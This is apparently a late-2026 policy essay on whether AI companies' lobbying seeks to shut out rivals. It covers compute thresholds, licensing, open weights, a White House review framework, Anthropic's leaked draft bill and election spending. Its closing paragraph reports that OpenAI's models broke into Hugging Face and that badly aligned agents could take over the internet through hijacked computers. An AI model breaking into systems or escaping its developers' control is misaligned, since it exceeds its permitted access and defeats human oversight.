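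If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, the compute threshold should rise with the frontier. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. Large developers that talk about weapons but propose a threshold of this kind would be choosing a rule that doesn't fit the danger they cite. But the rule would also be an odd way to protect their market, because it would place very little burden on smaller competitors.

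California removed the attorney general's power to change the definition of a large developer, and instead told a state department to send legislators recommendations on it every year from 2027. This makes the definition harder for industry to influence quietly, but also slower to correct.

### Licences and open weights

Disclosure takes some of a developer's staff time, while a licensing requirement can keep its product off the market. Suppose approval takes three months and costs $20 million. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models while it waited, and the fee would be about 0.04% of its annualised revenue. A start-up with $200 million in revenue would pay 10%, and if it had enough cash for nine months, it would use up a third of that before it could sell anything. The MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to verify models, and if there were only a few of these, developers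 might also have to queue.

A critic can accept that current thresholds spare small companies and still reasonably fear that future licensing rules will burden them. How much they would depends on which models need a licence. If only models at or near the frontier need one, the leading companies will wait for approval most often, because they release most of those models. If the regulator instead required a licence for every model above the fixed thresholds in current laws, many smaller developers would need one within a few years as more models crossed those thresholds.

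Some duties would also rule out publishing a model's weights. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to turn off their models on request, which an open-weight developer could not do because nobody can recall published weights. Under the SAFE AI Act, a developer would be liable for unintended actions its models take against other people, which an open-weight developer could do little to control after release.

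SB 53 avoids this problem. It counts making a model available for copying or modification as an ordinary way to deploy it, and its security provisions cover only *unreleased* weights. The difference suggests a way to tell a safety rule from a protectionist one. A rule that stops the release of a model that could help make a biological weapon is proportionate to the risk, even though closed developers gain from it, but a rule that stops the release of far less dangerous models would mostly protect the companies that sell access.

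Incumbents may also influence what the rules mean in practice. SB 53 asks large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The largest companies do most of the testing that such a consensus would draw on, and regulators may later expect everyone to follow it. Regulatory capture is more plausible here than in the threshold itself, but showing it would require identifying a practice that burdens newcomers heavily and adds little safety.

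### Is training compute a reasonable proxy for risk?

Sara Hooker made the best-known technical case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning, distillation, tool use and more time spent on each answer all make a model more capable with little extra training compute. A threshold fixed in advance will therefore miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

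Hooker led Cohere's research arm at the time. Cohere made relatively small models that a compute threshold would probably have exempted but a broader measure of risk might have covered. Her conclusion did not obviously serve her employer's interest, which is a reason to give it a little more weight.

Reasoning models strengthened her point. A developer can train a model below the threshold and then use a hundred times as much compute on each answer, and none of that extra compute counts as training. Caputo argued in January 2025 that this could weaken nearly every major regulation of frontier AI. The European Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, and he thought one would have to stretch that wording quite far to include compute used for answering. He also expected many more companies to produce frontier models, which would mean regulators could no longer rely on knowing who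 the leaders were.

Part of Caputo's argument is out of date. He wrote when leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs, but since early 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast as before, so large training runs still matter. His point about compute used after training still holds, as does the example of DeepSeek-R1.

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argued that compute is a good first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself decide what their developers must do. Pistillo and colleagues, who include Heim, likewise call it a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. They favor compute because it is essential to training and roughly tracks performance, and because developers can estimate it before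 they start and regulators can check it afterwards. Because large runs are expensive, a threshold also spares small companies, universities and individual researchers, an exemption these authors consider part of its purpose.

How much a compute threshold burdens the developers of harmless models depends on whether it only selects models for testing or also decides which ones are regulated. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a threshold picks out 40, including eight of the dangerous ones. Testing those 40 at $1 million each costs $40 million, against $1 billion for testing all 1,000. The developers of the 32 harmless models lose little if testing quickly clears their models, but a lot if crossing the threshold alone brings years of heavy duties. In both cases the threshold misses two dangerous models, which will go undetected unless the regulator has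 some other way to find them.

The European Act lets the Commission designate a model for regulation even if it falls below the compute threshold. California's SB 53 has no equivalent power because legislators removed models below the threshold from the bill. The criticism that compute is a poor proxy therefore applies more strongly to California's law, whose gap helps companies that can build capable models with little compute.

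Regulators also need to know how much compute was used to train a model, and outsiders' estimates for DeepSeek's models differ about 16-fold. Developers know their own figures, so a threshold works best where the law can make them report truthfully, and worst against a foreign company outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

### The White House framework of August 2026

In August the Trump administration completed a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Coverage depends on capability, not compute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. A developer may submit such a model for up to 30 days of review, during which the developer's own employees have limited access to it. Open-weight models are exempt.

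The burden of the government review fell on the leading AI companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies most affected, and reported that Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. The review is voluntary, but industry executives told Ramkumar it would be risky to skip it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Adam Thierer of R Street called it a "de facto licensing regime".

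A 30-day delay is long at the current pace. In early December, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by 93 days, so the delay would have cut the leaders' exclusive period by about a third if the open model's developer had reached that level without using the leaders' models. If the developer had relied on distilling those models, the delay would have held it back too, because it could not have distilled them until they were available.

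The exemption for open-weight models is a poor fit for a framework concerned with hacking. These models were already four to seven months behind on AISI's hacking tests, so a rule about state-of-the-art abilities would not have covered most of them anyway. The exemption matters only when an open-weight model reaches the frontier, which is when releasing it would be most dangerous and impossible to undo. It favours open-weight developers, among them Nvidia, which also sells chips to nearly everyone else. This does not prove that Nvidia or anyone else obtained the exemption by lobbying. The administration also wanted to avoid slowing American companies down, and Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

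The framework also couldn't do much about Chinese models, because its voluntary review depends on developers that want to cooperate with the American government. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes one policy adviser as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models.

Smaller developers were still unhappy, because the administration kept the framework secret. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the threshold for covered models is classified, and that officials share it with developers "as appropriate". Officials previewed the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, and reports that more than 25 organisations from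 the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

Nolan says the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles, or hurt them, because customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Purchasing rules would help to show which is happening. If banks, hospitals and government departments start to demand reviewed models, the review will give an advantage to the companies that went through it. Opening the review to any developer that asked would remove much of that advantage without making anyone less safe.

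The administration's agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX raises a similar question. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, and for now its costs fall on six very rich companies. But if these standards become the industry consensus that SB 53 refers to, later entrants will have to measure themselves against rules they did not help write.

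## What the companies have lobbied for

Since 2023 the large AI companies have mostly asked governments for lighter rules, or for one set of national rules in place of many state laws. They have seldom asked for rules that would shut out smaller American competitors. The main exceptions are the licensing schemes that OpenAI and Microsoft proposed in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have since also sought restrictions on Chinese developers.

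The table lists public statements beside requests to governments. Many of the requests were also made publicly, in open letters or formal submissions, but OpenAI's 2022 paper and Anthropic's draft bill stayed private until journalists obtained them.

| Company | Public statement | Request to a government | Who would gain from the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Government should license the most capable models (May 2023) | The EU should not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default (September 2022) | Every maker of general-purpose models |
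| OpenAI | The US should win with both open-weight and closed models (July 2026) | The US should relieve developers of state AI laws and consider bans on Chinese models (March 2025) | American developers, especially those that compete with DeepSeek |
| Anthropic | Congress should override state laws only with a law at least as strict (June 2026) | A draft bill that overrides state frontier laws and makes models hard to block (by September 2026) | Every frontier developer |
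| Anthropic | Selling advanced chips to China is dangerous (January 2025) | Export controls on chips (2026) | American developers, at Nvidia's expense |
| Google | AI is too important not to regulate (May 2023) | One federal law in place of state laws (March 2025) | Developers that operate in many states |
| Microsoft | Government should license advanced models and the data centres that run them (May 2023) | A ten-year freeze on state AI laws (June 2025) | Every developer |
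| Meta | Open-source AI is the path forward (July 2024) | Rejection of SB 1047 (2024), then the same freeze (June 2025) | Every developer, and open-weight developers most |
| Nvidia | Safe development happens in the open (June 2025) | Fewer limits on chip sales to China (2025) | Nvidia and Chinese developers |

### OpenAI's change of mind on licences

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain capability level and be able to withdraw the licence of any developer that broke its safety standards. Licensing lets a government control who may enter a market, and critics suspected that OpenAI wanted it for that purpose. But Altman also said the scheme should not slow small start-ups or open-source projects, and he wanted it to cover only models more capable than those then on sale.

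A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to soften the AI Act. OpenAI had argued in a September 2022 paper for European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it for high-risk purposes. The Act imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, including documentation and human oversight. Microsoft and Google had argued that these duties should fall on whoever puts a model to a risky use.

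This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks, because OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman testified, and GPT-3 was much less capable than anything he wanted to license. His later statements are harder to reconcile with his testimony. Within about a week, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

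OpenAI's reversal on licences does poorly on the revision test. Models had become far more capable, which by Altman's 2023 argument strengthened the case for licences. The political climate had also changed, with a new administration that disliked regulation. However, the reversal counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted licences as a barrier to competitors, because such a barrier would have been worth more to it in 2025, with DeepSeek and others close behind, than in 2023.

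In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. It also described DeepSeek as controlled by the Chinese state and suggested that the United States and its allies consider banning models produced in China. OpenAI cited privacy and security, including the possibility that the Chinese government could demand users' data. That worry is reasonable for an app that sends conversations to China, but it is a poor reason to ban weights that people run on their own machines. OpenAI did not say clearly whether the ban would cover such weights. Banning both would have removed a cheap competitor while protecting users' data little more than banning the app alone.

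### State safety bills and Sacks's accusation

California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, so a company that wanted to burden smaller rivals had little reason to support it. Such a company had little reason to oppose the bill either, unless it disliked the constraints on itself. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier safety and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, also opposed it.

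In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if it was amended. It asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted much of this, and Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. The amendments reduced the burden on every developer the bill covered, which fits a wish for fewer constraints, or a sincere worry about enforcing immature standards, much better than a wish to exclude competitors.

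Musk said California should probably pass the bill, although it would have covered xAI and imposed compliance costs on it. But xAI was then well behind OpenAI, and a law that slowed both companies might still have helped xAI.

Anthropic later became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, so the endorsement committed it to little that was new. Anthropic also praised the exemption for start-ups. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. That would have saved OpenAI some paperwork without hindering any competitor.

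The companies took similar positions on New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. After Governor Hochul signed an amended version that December, both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke well of it and asked for a federal standard.

The two companies disagreed more clearly over a Massachusetts bill in 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic praised the version the state Senate passed, while OpenAI wrote to lawmakers to object to its AI provisions and suggested a requirement closer to one in Illinois.

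CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Company lobbying may have caused this, but legislators may also have written existing practice into law because it was the only standard available.

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with under $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

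On SB 53, Amodei's argument is stronger than Sacks's. Sacks named no start-up that the law burdened, and the amendments Anthropic sought to SB 1047 weakened that bill. Anthropic helped get state laws passed, but to show regulatory capture, Sacks would also have had to show that those laws benefited Anthropic while harming the public. Sacks also had his own interests, as a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology start-ups.

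### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Google disagreed about AI licensing in 2023. Microsoft wanted licences both for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. This could have helped Microsoft both as a seller of data-centre capacity and as a major investor in OpenAI. Google told the Commerce Department that existing regulators should handle AI within their own fields, without a new AI agency. If licensing would have protected every incumbent, Google had a commercial reason to support it but did not.

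By 2025 these companies largely agreed that states should regulate AI less. The Financial Times reported that June that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to approve a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes how Amodei opposed the freeze in a newspaper essay and asked for federal transparency rules. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

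The companies had more success with the president. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had objected to a patchwork of state laws, and that in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting those laws. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of the industry, says that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI still want Congress to override all state AI laws.

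A freeze on state AI rules would have helped companies of every size, and small ones might have gained most, since they can least afford to study fifty sets of rules. Meta also resisted constraints in Europe. In July 2025 it declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

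### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic publicly proposed fairly strict rules that would let government block dangerous models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and the rules would cover models above 10^25 FLOP from companies that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but companies the size of MiniMax or Z.ai would still be exempt because of the revenue and spending thresholds. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous.

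On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was much gentler to developers.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the model would also have to threaten harm on the scale that California's law counts as catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend the model.

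*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

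For example, if half of Anthropic's revenue came from one model, suspending that model for 45 days would cost the company up to $2.9 billion at its second-quarter rate of $11.6 billion. A court that weighed this against $1 billion in property damage, roughly the smallest financial harm the draft counts, might refuse to order the suspension even if the damage were certain. If the potential damage were $100 billion, the suspension would be worth the cost if the chance of disaster were above about 3%.

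The same suspension would cost a developer with $200 million in annual revenue about $12 million. A court that balanced costs in this way would therefore block a small company's model more readily than a large one's. This is the only reported clause of the draft that clearly disadvantages smaller competitors, and it would affect only those that met the bill's tests for coverage.

Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Evaluators would have to register but could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

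The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children and enforce civil rights, but their legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore concluded that the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

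Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer:

- Every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents.
- Those that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million, must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
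- Those with at least $10 billion in spending and revenue above $5 billion must hire a licensed verifier to assess them continuously.

The low revenue test closes part of the gap in California's law, which exempts well-funded laboratories with few sales. The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise these thresholds without going back to Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

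| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Motive that the draft's wording suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Commerce must first persuade a court | Commerce can issue an order, for 45 days at first | Fear of the government, or a wish for fewer constraints |
| Harm that counts | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Nearly the same | None in particular, since California uses these figures |
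| Evaluators | Certify themselves | Need a federal licence | A wish for cheaper and easier audits |
| State laws | Overrides frontier safety laws and stops states from suspending models | Overrides similar laws | A wish for fewer constraints |
| Security, escapes and automated AI research | Goes further than FRONTIER | Weaker provisions | Concern about safety |

Some criticism of Anthropic's draft also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Developers would hire their own verifiers under both, so the real difference is licensing. The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the act would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

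Anthropic had a specific reason to fear the government, because the Commerce Department had ordered the suspension of its Fable 5 model in June. Requiring the department to go to court would make arbitrary orders harder, but the FRONTIER Act already addresses much of that concern. It gives the developer a fast hearing, where the department has to justify its order, and then an appeal to a court. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until the department won its case. This additional protection helps a company that wants to avoid interruptions more than it helps one that only wants fair treatment.

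Letting evaluators certify themselves would be a poor way to exclude rivals, because it keeps audits cheap for newcomers as well as for Anthropic. A company trying to exclude rivals would want a few expensive, licensed evaluators with long queues.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's public framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out things the company would like to see in law. He added that some members of Congress would not pass any law that left the states free to regulate, so Anthropic had to address their concerns. He promised clearer wording to preserve the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's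 ability to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking, but said it must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds.

Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He argued that when risks are irreversible, the government should take a model down before debating the decision. He also argued that Anthropic appeared to be putting its business interests first.

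Cimino's account of how the draft came about is plausible, and a bill that needs votes is likely to be weaker than a company's ideal, but this does not fully explain the draft. Anthropic had said publicly that federal law should replace state rules only if it was at least as rigorous, yet it was circulating text that overrode those rules and gave the regulator very little power. This is Anthropic's clearest failure so far on the test of consistency between public and private positions. It suggests that Anthropic wants safety rules it can comfortably follow, but offers little support for the charge that the company wants to keep others out.

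### Open weights and Chinese competitors

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and officials in Washington began to discuss restrictions on Chinese models. Twenty-five companies responded with an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", arguing that American leadership depends on models that developers everywhere can use. Prior (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal that the signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz.

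Nearly all of the letter's signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open-weight model, Hugging Face hosts such models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that can build on them without paying a closed developer. Meta signed even though it was reportedly preparing to keep its own next model closed, and Microsoft signed while selling access to OpenAI's closed models. By the standard critics apply to Anthropic, the letter provides little evidence of whether its signatories are sincere, because the policy it supports suits them.

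Agreement counts for more when it comes from people without a stake. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, worried that restrictions would cut off researchers' access to Chinese models, but that is a narrower claim than the companies'.

OpenAI was not among the letter's first signatories. Prior reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had been lobbying for tighter restrictions on open-weight releases because people might misuse them. Altman then praised the letter on 24 July, and OpenAI signed it within two days. If the report is right, OpenAI was privately lobbying for restrictions shortly before it publicly endorsed openness. Anthropic did not sign, which was consistent with its reported lobbying. Amazon did not sign either, although by December it had published the best American open-weight model, so a company's business does not always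 predict whether it will sign.

Restrictions on Chinese developers would exclude rivals more directly than any domestic safety law. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's technology without permission, and the Treasury raised the possibility of sanctions. Anthropic described the alleged distillation as theft. Anthropic was entitled to complain if it had evidence, but sanctions would also hurt the developer whose open-weight models came closest to Anthropic's models.

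The companies are similarly divided over chip exports. Anthropic wants controls that would leave its Chinese competitors with less compute, while Nvidia wants to sell chips to them. Export limits had cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that Nvidia won approval to sell AI chips to China and that lawmakers dropped new limits on such sales from a defence bill. Each company asks for the policy that suits it and gives a national reason. People without a stake also disagree about export controls, so their opinions do not settle which company has the better argument.

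### Spending on lobbying

Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) calculates that this was 61% more than a year earlier, and that the three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

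Anthropic has been spending more on lobbying than OpenAI. In the first quarter it reported $1.6 million to OpenAI's $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter it spent $1.97 million of the two companies' combined $3.17 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). These sums are small for companies of this size, with Anthropic's second-quarter spending equal to about 0.02% of its revenue that quarter.

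The whole industry spends much more. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counted $41.8 million in lobbying spending by 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations in the first half of 2026. A separate Issue One analysis (2026) found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, about two for every three members of Congress.

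### Spending on elections

Companies and investors have put more money into elections than into lobbying. Most of the election money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

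Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife are also among its biggest donors. It launched with about $100 million in August 2025 and had just over $20 million left after the election.

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic pledged $20 million to it in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Despite that headline, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave money to a non-profit associated with the network on condition that it not be spent on elections. Amodei himself gave $1 million. The condition on Anthropic's gift has limited force, because the gift could free the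 group's other money for elections.

In 2025, Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two of its own political committees, including one for California (Issue One, 2025).

More than a quarter of all the money went to one contest, the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger sum spent on his behalf, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

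OpenAI has endorsed the approach of the New York, California and Illinois laws as the basis for a national standard. In this contest, however, a committee that received large donations from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tried to defeat one of the New York law's authors. Brockman gave his own money, and his politics may differ from the company's policy, but both are evidence of how OpenAI's leaders would like the law to look.

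It is hard to tell from the advertisements what donors want. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One promoted a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". These messages make sense if the donors care about votes on AI and will support either party to get them.

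### Research on how companies influence policy

The 2024 interview study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Kevin Wei and colleagues, asked 17 AI policy experts what would count as regulatory capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss (15 of 17), followed by direct advocacy (13). Nine mentioned companies' control of information, seven named the media, and seven named companies' prestige among officials.

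If companies influence policy mainly by setting the agenda, counting lobbyists misses most of their influence. But the interviews record what 17 experts believed, and they can't establish how common a practice is or whether it changed a law. The experts also spoke before the current bills and super PACs existed. Still, they most feared that regulation would be missing or weak, which fits what the companies have requested since.

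*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies use their greater knowledge to swamp regulators with technical evidence, a tactic legal scholars call information capture. The researchers gathered comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI. Removing short submissions and mass campaigns left 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses. The researchers used language models to extract every source cited in the comments, and compared groups after adjusting for comment length.

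Businesses cited fewer sources than almost everyone else. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, compared with nearly ten in a university comment of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, but 64% of the staff research they cited had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

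Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. Their business category covers every kind of company that commented, so the few frontier developers might behave differently. Counting citations also cannot show who persuaded the regulator, because a company with good access to officials may not need to be cited to have influence. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work on federal rulemaking in which businesses had more influence than other commenters, and a study of 854 rules in which agencies that cited a comment usually left the binding text unchanged.

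### A barrier to rivals, or fewer rules?

The requests differ in whether they would burden a small American developer. The licences requested in 2023 might have, depending on the threshold. OpenAI's paper to the EU, the opposition to SB 1047, the freeze on state laws and most of Anthropic's draft would have helped such a developer or not affected it. Limits on open-weight releases would hurt a small developer that publishes its models, but the evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for them is a short news report. The antitrust waiver that Amodei reportedly wants is harder to classify, because its effect depends on what the large developers would then agree among themselves.

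The companies have therefore mostly sought fewer rules, which supports Ball's view that technology firms rarely lobby for moats. Their lobbying can often fairly be called self-serving because it weakens laws, not, as Gomez and Sacks alleged, because it shuts out rivals. If a strict law would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe, weakening it harms the public, however many competitors the developer has.

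This conclusion rests on publicly visible requests, and disclosure rules let companies keep a great deal private. A federal lobbying report gives the sum spent, the issues and the offices contacted, but need not state which side the company took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on in the second quarter. Nvidia could report the same subject even if it lobbied for the opposite policy.

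The totals are also hard to compare. Figures from the Project On Government Oversight imply that Nvidia spent about $2.9 million in the second quarter, but The Next Web says Nvidia spent less than Anthropic's $1.97 million. The two sources may have counted different filings. Meta's total covers everything it lobbies on, including children's safety and privacy, so nobody can tell how much concerned AI. Federal reports leave out state lobbying.

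Election records have similar gaps. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

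Anthropic's draft bill, the most revealing document of 2026, appears in none of these records. Outsiders learned its terms because somebody gave it to Politico. The public doesn't know how many drafts OpenAI, Google, Meta or Nvidia have sent to legislators. Requiring companies to publish any legislative text they circulate would reveal more about their aims than another quarter's spending totals.

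## Costly acts and people without a stake

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, these were costly signals, meaning acts that would be too expensive for someone who didn't hold the belief they express. The strength of such evidence depends on what the act cost, whether it restricts rivals more than the company itself, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether a market leader would have profited from it anyway.

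### Two early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI gave up little through this restraint. It had no product to sell, so it lost no revenue. It lost some goodwill among researchers, but the announcement brought it a lot of publicity. The staged release didn't bind anyone else either. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce the model. In August of that year, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, published their own version, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

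A year later OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 and sold access to the model, giving both safety and commercial reasons. Withholding weights now earned money, so it was no longer much evidence of OpenAI's sincerity.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in 2022. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and built a huge lead among consumers. Anthropic's choice did not restrict its rivals, and Anthropic probably lost a great deal by it. However, nobody knew in the spring how large the market would be, so Anthropic probably expected to lose much less.

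### What Anthropic promised in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

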